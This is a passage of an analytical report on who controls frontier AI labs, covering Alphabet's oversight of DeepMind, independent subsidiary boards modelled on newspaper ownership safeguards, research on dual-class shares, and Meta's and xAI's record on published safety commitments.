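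Neither company describes a reserved power. Senior management can replace the reviewers, and if the chief executive and the board both wanted to release a model, neither framework would let a reviewer block the release permanently.

Alphabet's best example of restraint came on September 30, 2026, when Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave only limited access (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers a trusted-access program called Fairwind and independent testing for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google was under heavy competitive pressure that summer, so the decision supports the view that a commercial parent can delay a release. It doesn't show whether a parent will overrule its lab,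 because the lab may have wanted the restriction.

### When the parent needs the technology

A parent can restrain a lab only if it is willing to do without the lab's next model, and Google has staked much of its future on AI. It pledged to spend up to S$262.5 billion (about US$205 billion) in 2026 to support its AI ambitions, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). It is also pushing its lab to move faster, and has concentrated its AI leadership at its California headquarters to speed up Gemini's development and compete better with Anthropic and OpenAI.

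Competition affects the safety rules too. When Google's staff judge whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, they may consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This is logical, since one more such model may add little danger. But if every lab reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

A parent may also move the people who look for risks. DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that Google was transferring about 90 staff who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its lobbying and public policy organization. Some people at the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. A team outside the lab could in principle be freer to criticize it, but lobbyists have their own reasons to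 want favorable findings about its models.

Defenders of parent-company control can reply that independent labs depend on AI even more than Google does. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on revenue from their models and money from investors, while Google can fund itself from search advertising. Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed by months without threatening Google's survival, but the same delay could put a small lab with one product out of business.

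This reply works if the parent's ordinary business is safe whatever happens in AI. It is weaker if people start asking a rival's chatbot instead of Google, because a delay at the lab then costs the parent its main source of income. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left in August to co-found a public benefit corporation, with Alphabet as a founding investor. Nolan reports that Dean said working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that may not be in the company's purest financial interests.

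### The founders above the parent

A parent company has its own controlling shareholders unless its votes are widely spread. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the Class B shares, which gives them a joint majority of the votes. If they agreed, they could replace Alphabet's board, and the new board could replace Sundar Pichai as chief executive and change DeepMind's safety policy. Critics can therefore describe Alphabet's oversight of DeepMind as a form of founder control, held by Google's founders, who do not run the lab.

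Brin worked to motivate Google's staff around the August reshuffle, as he had after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Both times, Google was trying to catch up with rivals. Brin holds a quarter of the votes, so he hardly needs to threaten managers, who know what he wants and what he and Page could do with their combined votes.

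One reply is that Page and Brin control Alphabet only if they vote together. They could also lose their joint majority by selling a small part of their holdings, because Class B shares generally become Class A shares, which carry fewer votes, when the holder sells them. At the April 2026 figures, selling roughly 70 million of their 748 million shares would be enough. If Brin sold all of his, Page would have about 35% of the votes.

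Page and Brin also have more people between them and the lab than a founder who runs an AI company directly. To drop a safety test against the lab's wishes, they would need the cooperation of directors and executives, who have their own legal duties and can object, resign or warn the public. Such resistance may delay the change, though it can't stop two determined founders. It would be a weaker safeguard at SpaceX, where Elon Musk both controls and leads the parent. At Microsoft, no founder could force the change, but the board answers to ordinary investors, and founders say they need extra votes to resist such investors' demand for profit.

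## The case for an independent board inside a subsidiary

If a parent company wants to release a model that its lab considers dangerous, the lab's directors normally have to agree. With an independent board at the lab, the parent would still own the lab, fund it and take its profits, but it could not release a model or weaken the safety policy without the consent of directors it had not chosen. Supporters hope this would give the lab a parent's money and patience without giving the parent final authority over safety.

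### Three beliefs behind the idea

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) identify three beliefs behind letting self-appointed mission guardians, such as an independent subsidiary board, override investors, but they are skeptical of the results.

One argument for an independent board is that a company should be run partly for the benefit of society. This is easier to defend for AI than for most products. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon would mostly harm people who never dealt with the company. Governments usually protect such people, but Fried and Reiter accept that AI could threaten humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly. They doubt that one or two careful companies would help much, because less careful rivals would take the opportunities those companies gave up. This doubt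 is weaker if the careful lab is months ahead, since a delay then gives everyone else time to prepare. It also doesn't apply to some safety commitments, such as guarding a model against theft, which keeps that model away from thieves whatever rivals do.

Some also believe that directors chosen by investors won't put society first. Investors can replace these directors and often pay them in shares. But investors sometimes want caution too. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon although no independent board could have forced it to. An independent board therefore helps only when the parent's interests differ from the public's, for example when the parent would lose its lead by delaying a release and people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from it. Such cases may be rare, but they are when a parent is most tempted to break a safety commitment.

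Supporters also have to believe that people who answer to neither investors nor the public can represent society. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". The best argument for such directors is the one for giving judges secure tenure. People who can't lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision, and gain nothing from the opposite one, are freer to decide on the merits. But independent directors also aren't rewarded for being right, because nobody can measure a benefit to society well enough to base a bonus on it. Outsiders also can't replace members who are lazy or preoccupied with a cause of their own. Critics such as Weiss worry that such directors will do too little when money is short. Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission.

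Judges also apply written law, and higher courts can reverse them. A board is more like a court when it decides whether a model has passed a stated test than when it decides what benefits humanity, which is a reason to give independent directors a narrow job.

### What the agreement has to settle

Newspaper takeovers are useful models because governments and sellers have often wanted to protect editors from a new owner. When Rupert Murdoch's British company, now called News UK, bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, the government required the papers' holding company to have six independent national directors. News UK's *Undertakings instead of conditions attached to the Secretary of State's consent* shows the original terms alongside a 2019 revision. A 2011 *Witness Statement* by the directors Bagnall, Eccles and colleagues describes how they worked.

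In 2007 Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal. The companies' *Agreement* set up a special committee of five outsiders. The committee can go to court to enforce its decisions, according to Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007).

| | The Times, 1981 | Dow Jones, 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses new members | The independent directors. The chairman can object, but their nominee joins if the two sides can't agree within four months | The committee, subject to the company's approval, which it can't unreasonably withhold |
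| What needs their consent | Appointing or dismissing either editor; selling the papers | Appointing or removing up to three top editors, or changing their authority |
| Who sets the budget | The newspaper company's directors | The company, whose decision is final |
| Who settles disputes with editors | The independent directors, whose decision is binding | The committee, whose decision is binding |
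| Sources | News UK; Bagnall and colleagues | News Corporation |

A parent that can choose the members' successors can gain control of the board as their terms expire. Three of the Dow Jones committee's five seats came up for renewal by the end of 2013, so if the parent had been free to fill them, it could have chosen a majority within about six years of the purchase. DeepMind's founders once proposed to Google a board divided equally among the lab, the parent and outsiders. Whoever picks the outsiders on such a board could settle every dispute between the lab and the parent. Letting members choose their own successors avoids this problem, but the members may come to share the same blind spots.

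Reserved powers have to be specific, because a parent keeps every power that the agreement doesn't take away. The Times directors noted that their terms did not cover the quality of the journalism or reporters' methods of getting information. If an AI lab's board can veto only releases, the parent can rewrite the test that a model has to pass. The board would also need a veto over changes to the safety policy and over the choice of who runs the tests.

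Control of the budget and the chief executive is harder to share. A chief executive appointed by the parent has little reason to bring awkward questions to the board, and at Ben & Jerry's the parent, Unilever, could appoint the chief executive. But a board that set the whole budget would be running the business, and few companies would buy a lab on those terms. A guaranteed minimum budget for safety testing would be easier to negotiate.

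The board also needs information early enough to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the technical ability to stop an AI system provides little protection unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it. Directors who meet four times a year might not hear about a dangerous model until after its release. To prevent this, the agreement could require the lab to send them test results weeks before a release and let them question the testers without managers in the room.

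A board that can't sue has to rely on the parent to enforce the agreement against itself. A lab's board would need a way to get a court order within days, because paying damages can't undo the release of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It would also need its own money for lawyers.

Finally, the terms have to survive a sale. Powers attached to a special class of shares remain in place if the parent sells the whole company, but not if it sells the lab's models and transfers the staff to another company. A contract normally binds only the parties that signed it, so the new owner could ignore the old promises. To prevent this, the board needs a veto over the sale of important assets, as the independent directors had at The Times.

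### How a parent can get round a veto

Suppose a lab has 500 staff, 40 of whom test models for dangerous capabilities. It can't release a model unless a majority of its five independent directors agree. The parent sets the lab's budget and can transfer its staff. In testing, a new model gives too much help with designing a pathogen, so the directors block its release and ask for three more months of work on the safeguards. The parent wants to start selling the model now.

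The parent could first cut the testers' computing budget in half. If computing power is what limits their work, the three months become six, and the staff can see that the directors' request is holding up the product. If staff bonuses depend on the release, many employees will want the directors to give in.

The parent company could then move 25 of the 40 testers to its cloud business, which may need more security staff. The remaining 15 couldn't answer all the directors' questions. The directors would have to either approve the model without good evidence that it is safe or keep refusing without good evidence that it is dangerous, which would look more unreasonable the longer it went on.

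The parent could also transfer the researchers who built the model to another subsidiary, leaving the lab with little to release, and have them train a similar model there. The directors can veto only the lab's releases, so the parent could release the new model without their approval.

The parent has not broken any express term of the agreement. The directors could sue under the duty of good faith that Delaware law implies in every contract, but courts apply this duty narrowly and rarely use it to override powers that a contract expressly grants.

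The veto still makes the release slower and more expensive. Training a second model might take months, and researchers who dislike the plan may resign or talk to the press. A better agreement could extend the veto to any model built with the lab's staff or code, and require the directors' consent before the parent moves any testers. But each restriction makes the lab less useful to the parent, which may then offer a lower price or refuse to buy it.

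### How the newspaper safeguards worked

Within about a year, the independent directors of The Times forced Murdoch to reverse a decision to move ownership of the two newspapers' titles to another of his companies. The move had been made without their consent, and they were furious. Harold Evans, who had been editor of The Times, later described this to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press (*Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012*, 2012). He said that only two of the nine directors had attended the board meeting that approved the move.

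This was an unusually easy case because the transfer was a single formal act, the terms clearly covered it, and the company could undo it. Releasing an AI model is also a single formal act, but it can be impossible to undo, so a lab's board would have to intervene before the release.

The directors did less for Evans himself. The 1981 terms gave him control of the paper's staff and content within an annual budget, but he testified that he never received a budget in twelve months and needed written authorization even to send a reporter to a fire. When Murdoch asked the independent directors to approve Evans's resignation, they replied that the decision was up to Evans. Four of them backed him, but he was demoralized and resigned in March 1982.

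Murdoch gave the inquiry a different account, which *Sir Harold Evans* (Ponsford, 2012) reports alongside Evans's. He said he had never tried to influence the paper's editorial line and had dismissed Evans because the staff were close to revolt. John Biffen, the trade secretary, told Parliament that nobody had infringed the conditions and that Evans could have taken his case to the independent directors (Hansard, 1982). Evans said he had asked them for help. Whichever account is right, a veto over dismissals does little to help an editor who no longer wants to stay.

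The directors used their veto again in January 2013, a month after James Harding left as editor of The Times because Murdoch wanted someone else. According to Press Gazette, the directors declined to approve the company's choices of editor for both papers because of concerns about the 1981 terms, which required the papers to stay separate. The company appointed the same two men as "acting" editors. The directors confirmed them after receiving new written assurances that the papers would stay separate, according to InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed*. The veto did not change who edited the papers, but it gave the directors bargaining power.

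Bagnall and her fellow directors believed their main value was as a deterrent, "the editorial equivalent of a nuclear weapon". They pointed out that both papers had reported freely on phone hacking at the News of the World, another Murdoch paper. This is some evidence of independence, though the directors were assessing their own usefulness, and the editors might have covered the scandal anyway. The directors also admitted that an owner can get rid of an editor without formally dismissing them.

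The government ended the arrangement at the company's request in February 2022 (UK Parliament, *Media Update*, 2022). The independent directors did not resist. According to Likierman, in *Letters from Editors and INDs*, they had advised that the terms were no longer relevant and that the editors' own contracts would protect independence best. Seventeen directors of the holding company left the following month (Tobitt, *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end*, 2022). The company proposed replacing the independent directors with a committee of at least three people.

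When the Bancroft family was selling Dow Jones, it first wanted more than a right of approval. CJR's *Conflicts at Dow Jones* describes a proposal for a separate board on which five directors from outside News Corporation would have had the sole right to hire and fire the top editors. The family settled for the special committee instead.

Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's managing editor, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the takeover, writing that the new owners should have an editor of their choice. The committee learned of the resignation only afterwards and complained that this "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", according to Talking Biz News. It decided that there was "no practical way to 'unresign' Brauchli", according to Poynter (2011). It then approved his successor, Robert Thomson, the publisher whom News Corporation had put above Brauchli. WARC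 reports that the committee called the process unacceptable and received an apology.

CJR's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008) argues that the committee could have acted earlier. The agreement required the committee's consent to major changes in an editor's job, and Thomson's arrival had changed Brauchli's job. But Brauchli had not objected, and he wrote in his resignation letter, published by Talking Biz News, that the owners had not imposed political or business views on the paper's coverage. The committee may therefore have failed to protect the editor without any harm to the journalism. The Journal still needs the committee's approval to appoint a new editor-in-chief, according to a 2026 announcement from Dow Jones.

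Reuters put its safeguard above the whole company instead of inside a subsidiary. When the news agency prepared to sell shares to the public in 1984, one member of Parliament called it a far more important national institution than the auction house Christie's (Hansard, 1984). Its owners created the Founders Share Company, now the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. Its trustees hold a single special share, which lets them outvote all other shareholders to stop anyone from taking control or weakening the agency's principles of independence. No shareholder was supposed to hold 15% or more.

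The main test came in 2007, when the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The deal would give the Thomson family a majority of the combined company, far above the limit. The trustees could have blocked it, but they made an exception for the family on condition that the principles applied to the whole new company. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, said that Reuters' future came first, because the principles would mean nothing if the agency was too weak to survive.

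## Do dual-class shares entrench founders?

A founder with most of the votes can stay in control however badly the company does. Critics of dual-class shares call this entrenchment and argue that it keeps bad controllers in place. Defenders reply that good controllers need the same protection, because investors can't always tell them from bad ones. When Meta's market value fell in 2022, investors blamed its dual-class shares, according to a recent revision of *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual Class Shares* (2019). Mark Zuckerberg was spending billions on virtual reality, and nobody could outvote him. By early 2024 the share price had reached a new high, so defenders can cite the episode too.

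If extra votes keep founders in charge for longer, they can protect a careful founder's safety commitments through several bad years, but can also give a reckless founder just as long to do damage. Both effects are smaller if founders with extra votes leave at the usual rate anyway.

### Why a shrinking stake matters

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue against permanent dual-class shares in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). Founders tend to sell shares as they get older and richer. With ten votes per share, they can sell most of their equity and keep control, and Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that founders' incentives get worse as they sell.

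Suppose a founder wants the company to buy a friend's business. The deal would destroy $100 million of the company's value and be worth $15 million to the founder personally. With 40% of the equity, the founder would lose $40 million to gain $15 million, and would drop the idea. With 10%, the founder would lose only $10 million and come out $5 million ahead. In general, a controller who owns a fraction *α* of the equity profits from any decision whose private benefit *B* is greater than *αL*, where *L* is the company's loss. A controller with 40% therefore profits if the company's loss is less than two and a half times the private benefit, while one with 10% profits if it is less than ten times.

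Founders who own a smaller share of the equity have less reason to give up their extra votes. Suppose that switching to one vote per share would make the company worth $1 billion more, and that control is worth $300 million to the founder. A founder with 40% of the equity would gain $400 million and agree to the switch. A founder with 10% would gain $100 million and refuse, although the shareholders as a group would be $700 million better off, even after subtracting the $300 million the founder loses by giving up control.

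Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore recommend sunset clauses, under which founders' extra votes would expire unless the other shareholders voted to renew them. They add that a founder's advantages fade, since the best person to lead a startup may not be the best one to lead a large company twenty years later. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, wants the main American exchanges to refuse to list dual-class companies unless the extra votes end within seven years.

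Kim and Michaely (2019), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset. But most of these clauses take effect only when the controller transfers the shares or lets their stake fall below some level, so the controller decides whether the sunset ever happens. Companies can also extend a sunset. Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2024), in *Extending dual-class stock*, note that Delaware courts have applied their demanding "entire fairness" test to extensions, although one court accepted an extension at the advertising technology company The Trade Desk.

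### Do chief executives stay longer?

If extra votes entrench founders, the chief executives of dual-class companies should keep their jobs longer. Adams and Ferreira tested this in September 2026 on American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. They started with 4,969 offerings and were left with 3,290 companies after excluding offerings of very cheap shares and those by investment funds, shell companies and companies with "UP-C" structures, which combine a corporation with a partnership, usually for tax reasons. About 35% of the companies that listed in 2025 gave some shares more votes than others, up from roughly 10% in 2000. Among technology companies, the proportion was 8.6% for listings up to 2012 and 38% for later ones.

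Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, gives a higher figure for 2025, 41%, even though Adams and Ferreira took their list of offerings from his database. Of the 90 companies he includes, 37 had two or more classes of shares. Adams and Ferreira's figure is probably lower because they exclude UP-C companies, which usually have a second class of shares, and companies missing from other financial databases. Renaissance Capital, which researches public offerings, put the figure at 32% partway through 2025. It counted 50 companies with super-voting shares, which implies about 156 offerings, many more than Ritter includes for the whole year.

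Measuring how long chief executives stay is tricky, because many are still in office. If someone took a company public in 2023 and still runs it, a simple average treats them as having lasted only a couple of years. Dual-class listings are more recent on average, so this makes their chief executives look short-lived. Adams and Ferreira tried several methods and got different answers, in years after listing:

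| Method | All chief executives, single-class | All chief executives, dual-class | Founders, single-class | Founders, dual-class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average so far, listings from 2000 to 2025 | 4.36 | 3.64 | 5.04 | 4.13 |
| Average so far, listings from 2000 to 2015 | 5.17 | 6.04 | 6.14 | 8.28 |
| Expected years in office out of the first ten | 6.53 | 6.24 | 7.12 | 7.25 |

The estimate in the last row handles unfinished tenures best because it comes from a survival curve, which counts each chief executive for as long as the data cover them without assuming that they then left. On this measure, founders of dual-class companies stay about seven weeks longer than founders of single-class companies, with a confidence interval from six months shorter to nine months longer. The method can detect a difference in tenure, since it shows that founders as a group stay 1.12 years longer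 than other chief executives, with a confidence interval well above zero.

Adams and Ferreira find no clear evidence that dual-class shares keep chief executives in office. However, the estimate in the last row stops ten years after listing, and critics worry most about founders who stay longer. Among the older listings, dual-class founders lasted two years longer on average, but that comparison includes only 61 of them, and Adams and Ferreira warn that the 2015 cutoff is arbitrary. They also list the 21 founders, including Zuckerberg, who were still chief executive at least eleven years after a dual-class listing, and suggest that a few extreme cases may have created the impression that founders never leave.

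Founders can also give up the top job without giving up control. Google, now Alphabet, has changed chief executives twice since it listed in 2004, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin still jointly hold a majority of the votes. Researchers who looked only at chief executives' tenure would count two departures and conclude that the founders were not entrenched.

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, compared chief executive departures at 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with departures at similar single-class companies, two for each. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Takeovers accounted for the whole difference, since buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from takeovers, between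 7% and 8% of chief executives left each year in both groups. Aran and colleagues estimate that poor performance led to 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Dual-class companies are surprisingly ready to replace their leaders. One possible reason is that many leaders don't have enough votes to prevent it. Field and Lowry's 2022 study of listings since 1988 found that the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class companies. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Aran and colleagues found no link between a chief executive's own voting power and the chance of leaving.

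Founders may also leave because their companies need outside money. Aran and Pollman's *Ousted* points out that companies have pushed out a substantial number of founders despite their various kinds of power. Adam Neumann stepped down as chief executive of the office company WeWork in 2019 while he still had a majority of the votes. WeWork's attempt to go public had failed, it was running out of cash, and its investors wanted him to leave. Frontier labs that need outside money for computing power could face the same pressure.

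Share prices rose when dual-class companies announced that a chief executive was leaving, but not when single-class companies did. Investors may have thought those departures were overdue, which would fit the critics' view. But most of the dual-class departures happened well before any sunset clause took effect, so Aran and colleagues question how much sunsets matter.

### How extra votes could make control easier to transfer

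In theory, separating votes from profits can make it easier to replace a controller, even though critics would expect dual-class companies to have fewer takeovers. *Unbundling Ownership and Control* (Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, 2015) explains how with a mathematical model. The 2026 study of tenure, which Daniel Ferreira also co-wrote, uses this model to help interpret its results.

Suppose an insider runs a company and owns a fraction *r* of its shares, while an outsider owns the rest and might run it better. The company's expected profit depends only on the ability of whoever runs it. Each person knows their own ability but has only a general idea of the other's.

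If control comes with the shares, an outsider has to buy shares from the insider to take over. The insider knows what the shares are worth under current management and has a reason to exaggerate it to get a higher price. The outsider knows what they would be worth under new management and has a reason to understate it. To get honest answers, a deal must make telling the truth worthwhile for both, and this costs more when more shares change hands. If it costs more than better management would add, the deal fails and the worse manager stays.

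Now suppose that control can change hands without a sale of shares or any other payment. The insider and the outsider each state how much profit the company would make under them, and whoever gives the higher figure runs it. For example, the insider might own 40% of a company that would make $60 million a year under the insider and $80 million under the outsider. If both are honest, the outsider takes over, and the insider's 40% rises from $24 million to $32 million. If the insider falsely claims $90 million, the insider keeps the job but still gets only $24 million. Lying doesn't help either of them, so the better manager ends up in charge.

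This version ignores the risk that a manager with very few shares will divert the company's money. Ferreira and colleagues therefore require the person in charge to own at least a fraction *s* of the shares. Control can still move by itself if *r* lies between *s* and 1 − *s*, because then both people already own enough. Otherwise, some shares have to change hands. The best arrangement gives an incoming outsider only the minimum, *s*, and leaves the departing insider with everything else as a "golden parachute" paid in shares. If every level of ability between the lowest and highest is equally likely, and *s* is no more than two-thirds, the better manager can always take charge as long as the insider starts with no more than

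(1 + √(1 − 4*s*/3)) / 2

of the shares.

The voting rules could also set the minimum, *s*. With one vote per share, a controller needs about half the shares. Setting *s* to one half gives a limit of 79%, and control can move without a trade only if each person owns exactly half. With ten-vote shares, *s* could be as low as one eleventh, which gives a limit of 97%. Control can then move without a trade if the insider owns anything from 9% to 91%.

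The result depends on both people caring only about profit. A founder who loves the job, or who wants to decide personally how the world gets AGI, may refuse to step aside even if the shares would be worth more. Ferreira and colleagues had closely held companies in mind, where a few large owners can negotiate, and they warn against using the model to predict hostile takeovers. The model therefore suits a startup with a few investors better than Meta, whose other shares belong to many people.

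Evidence from takeovers gives the theory limited support. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) followed 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. By 2004, buyers had acquired about half of them, the same proportion as among comparable single-class companies. But among the younger companies that Aran and colleagues studied, takeovers were half as common at dual-class companies as at single-class ones.

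Making control easier to transfer would not necessarily help safety. In the model, control goes to whoever can make the company most profitable, and that person might earn more by dropping the founder's promises.

### What happens to the company's value

Most research on dual-class shares is about whether they make a company worth less to outside investors. The usual measure is Tobin's *q*, the company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

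Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) assembled the first comprehensive data on American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Tobin's *q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets, was generally lower where the gap between votes and equity was larger. It was higher where insiders had more equity and lower where they had more votes.

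These patterns don't prove that extra votes lower a company's value, since other differences between the companies might explain both. Gompers and his co-authors tried to isolate the effect using facts from the time of listing, such as whether the company was named after a person. The effect of votes then almost disappeared, while the effect of equity mostly remained. The study therefore supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about small stakes better than it supports a general case against extra votes. However, the method works only if the name affects value through the share structure alone, which Adams and Ferreira doubt because a company named after a person often still involves the founder or the founder's family.

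Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked more directly for signs that insiders were wasting money. They studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003, in which insiders had 67% of the votes and 39% of the equity on average. Where insiders had more votes relative to their equity:

- investors put a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held;
- chief executives received higher pay;
- the share price reacted worse when the company announced an acquisition;
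- large capital spending did less for shareholders.

All four patterns were stronger where insiders had a majority of the votes. Adams and Ferreira object that the ratio of votes to equity rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell equity, so researchers can't tell from the ratio which of the two does the harm. Masulis and his co-authors also did not correct for companies choosing their own share structure, because they thought the available methods could make the estimates worse.

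The company's age matters too. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies from the same industry that had similar assets and profits and went public within two years of them. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20, 14% higher than the others' 2.81. After adjustment for other differences, the dual-class companies still had a higher *q* through the sixth year, but from the seventh year theirs was about 0.2 lower.

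Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the initial premium. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where this gap had widened, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict. Cremers and his co-authors favor sunset clauses that end the extra votes, but no earlier than the seventh year. Founders rarely adopt such clauses voluntarily, and only about 18% of the dual-class companies gave up their extra votes within nine years.

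Two other studies fit this pattern. Kim and Michaely found that share prices rose by 4.4% when mature companies announced a return to a single class of shares, but not when young companies did. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that when Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure later in life and fell slightly at those that had started with it. The Belgian case is useful because the companies did not choose the change, although Adams and Ferreira have doubts about the statistics.

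Dual-class companies seem to give investors better returns. Ritter calculated returns for investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading and held for up to three years. For companies that listed from 1980 to 2024, the average return was 29.5% at dual-class companies and 18.0% at single-class companies. Dual-class technology companies beat other companies of similar size and valuation by 18.6 percentage points, while single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. Outside technology, dual-class companies trailed by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8.

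These studies conflict partly because they measure different things. If investors expect a founder to waste a tenth of the company's value, a share that would otherwise sell for $100 might sell for $90. People who buy at $90 then earn a normal return, even though the founder does waste the money. This could explain why Gompers and his co-authors found a lower *q* at companies with large gaps between votes and equity, but no unusual returns at dual-class companies. Ritter also measured returns over only three years, and Cremers and his co-authors found that the discount doesn't begin until the seventh.

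Dual-class companies have also changed. In the 1990s, many were family firms or media businesses. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found that founder-controlled dual-class companies made up 3% of listings between 1994 and 2006, and 19% between 2017 and 2019. Other samples mix founders with parent companies. In Field and Lowry's data, a corporate parent held the extra votes in about 22% of dual-class listings. Parents seem to give up this control much sooner than founders do. Within five years, 30% of the former subsidiaries had moved to a single class of shares and buyers had acquired another 32%, compared with 6% and 15% of similar dual-class companies without a corporate parent.

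Founders of promising companies can also demand better terms. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founders were more likely to have control when private funding was plentiful, which suggests that they got extra votes because investors were competing to back them. Dual-class technology companies may therefore do well because they have the best founders, who can insist on extra votes, rather than because the votes help.

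### Measuring kept promises

None of these studies tracked whether companies kept their promises to the public. A founder can remain chief executive for twenty years but abandon a safety commitment in the second year, and the company's value may rise as a result. Masulis and his co-authors come closest to examining a controller who puts other people's interests last, but the people they studied were shareholders, who can at least look to the share price for warning.

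A better study would collect companies' specific public promises, such as completing a certain test before each release, and record how long each one lasted. Researchers who did not know who controlled each company would decide whether it had kept, weakened or broken its promise. They could then apply Adams and Ferreira's survival method to promises instead of chief executives, and compare companies controlled by founders, parent companies, mission guardians or nobody.

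The researchers would also have to record when each promise became harder to keep, such as when a rival released a similar product first, because a promise nobody has had a reason to break will last under any controller. They would need to separate bad changes from good ones, since a lab that replaces a useless test with a better one has technically dropped a commitment. Outside experts could judge the stated reason for each change using only what the company knew at the time.

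There are too few frontier labs to test whether founder-controlled companies break fewer promises. Suppose companies with no controller break 30% of their promises within five years, and founder-controlled companies break 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 290 promises in each group, and more if promises made by the same company tend to be broken together. They would have to include promises from other industries, such as those about privacy, pollution, drug trials or editorial independence, and then argue that AI labs behave similarly.

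Careful founders may be the ones who seek control, which would bias even a large sample. Researchers could get around this problem by studying sunset clauses with fixed dates. If a charter written in 2015 ends the founder's majority in 2025, the timing doesn't depend on how tempting it is to break a promise in 2025. Researchers could compare how well such companies kept their promises in the two years before and after the date, using companies with later sunsets as a comparison group. The founder and investors would know the date in advance and might change their behavior early, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of losing control.

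## Have founder-controlled AI companies kept their safety commitments?

Meta and xAI are the clearest test cases, because each builds frontier models and has one founder who can outvote everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg has about 13% of Meta's equity and 61% of its votes. Elon Musk has about 42% of the equity and more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Both companies have kept some safety commitments and weakened or missed others, and xAI's record is worse.

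| Date | Company | Commitment | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | xAI | Benefit-corporation status, with a stated public purpose | Dropped in May 2024 |
| May 2024 | Both | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Meta kept it; xAI had only a draft |
| February 2025 | Meta | Stop developing any model that poses a critical risk | Weakened in April 2026 |
| February 2025 | xAI | Finish the framework within three months | Missed by another three months |
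| February 2025 | xAI | Share the results of safety tests | Missed when Grok 4 came out in July 2025; met in August |
| May 2025 | xAI | Publish Grok's standing instructions and review every change | Published them, but the review did not prevent the next failure |
| April 2026 | Meta | Publish a safety report for each major release | Kept for Muse Spark, the first model it applied to |

### Meta's safety framework

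At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, xAI and other AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The frameworks would set out which risks each company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Meta met the deadline. It said in its *Frontier AI Framework* that it would not release a model that posed a high risk of catastrophe and would stop developing one that posed a critical risk.

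Meta replaced this document in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The response to a critical risk is now "Develop with Mitigations", and development can continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta decides what is acceptable. The expert reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale technological risks, call this backsliding. The retreat is partial, because Meta still promises to continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

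The new framework is stricter in other ways. The old one covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the new one adds the risk of people losing control of an AI system. Meta also promises a public safety report for each major release and protection for employees who report violations. However, a harm falls under the framework only if it is catastrophic, plausible, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta leaves harms that build up gradually to its other safety processes.

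Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI operation, in the same week. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had tested the model extensively under the new framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the promised safety report, and outside evaluators had access to versions of the model before release. Meta therefore kept its new promise the first time, but it had written the promise when the model was nearly ready, so keeping it required little sacrifice.

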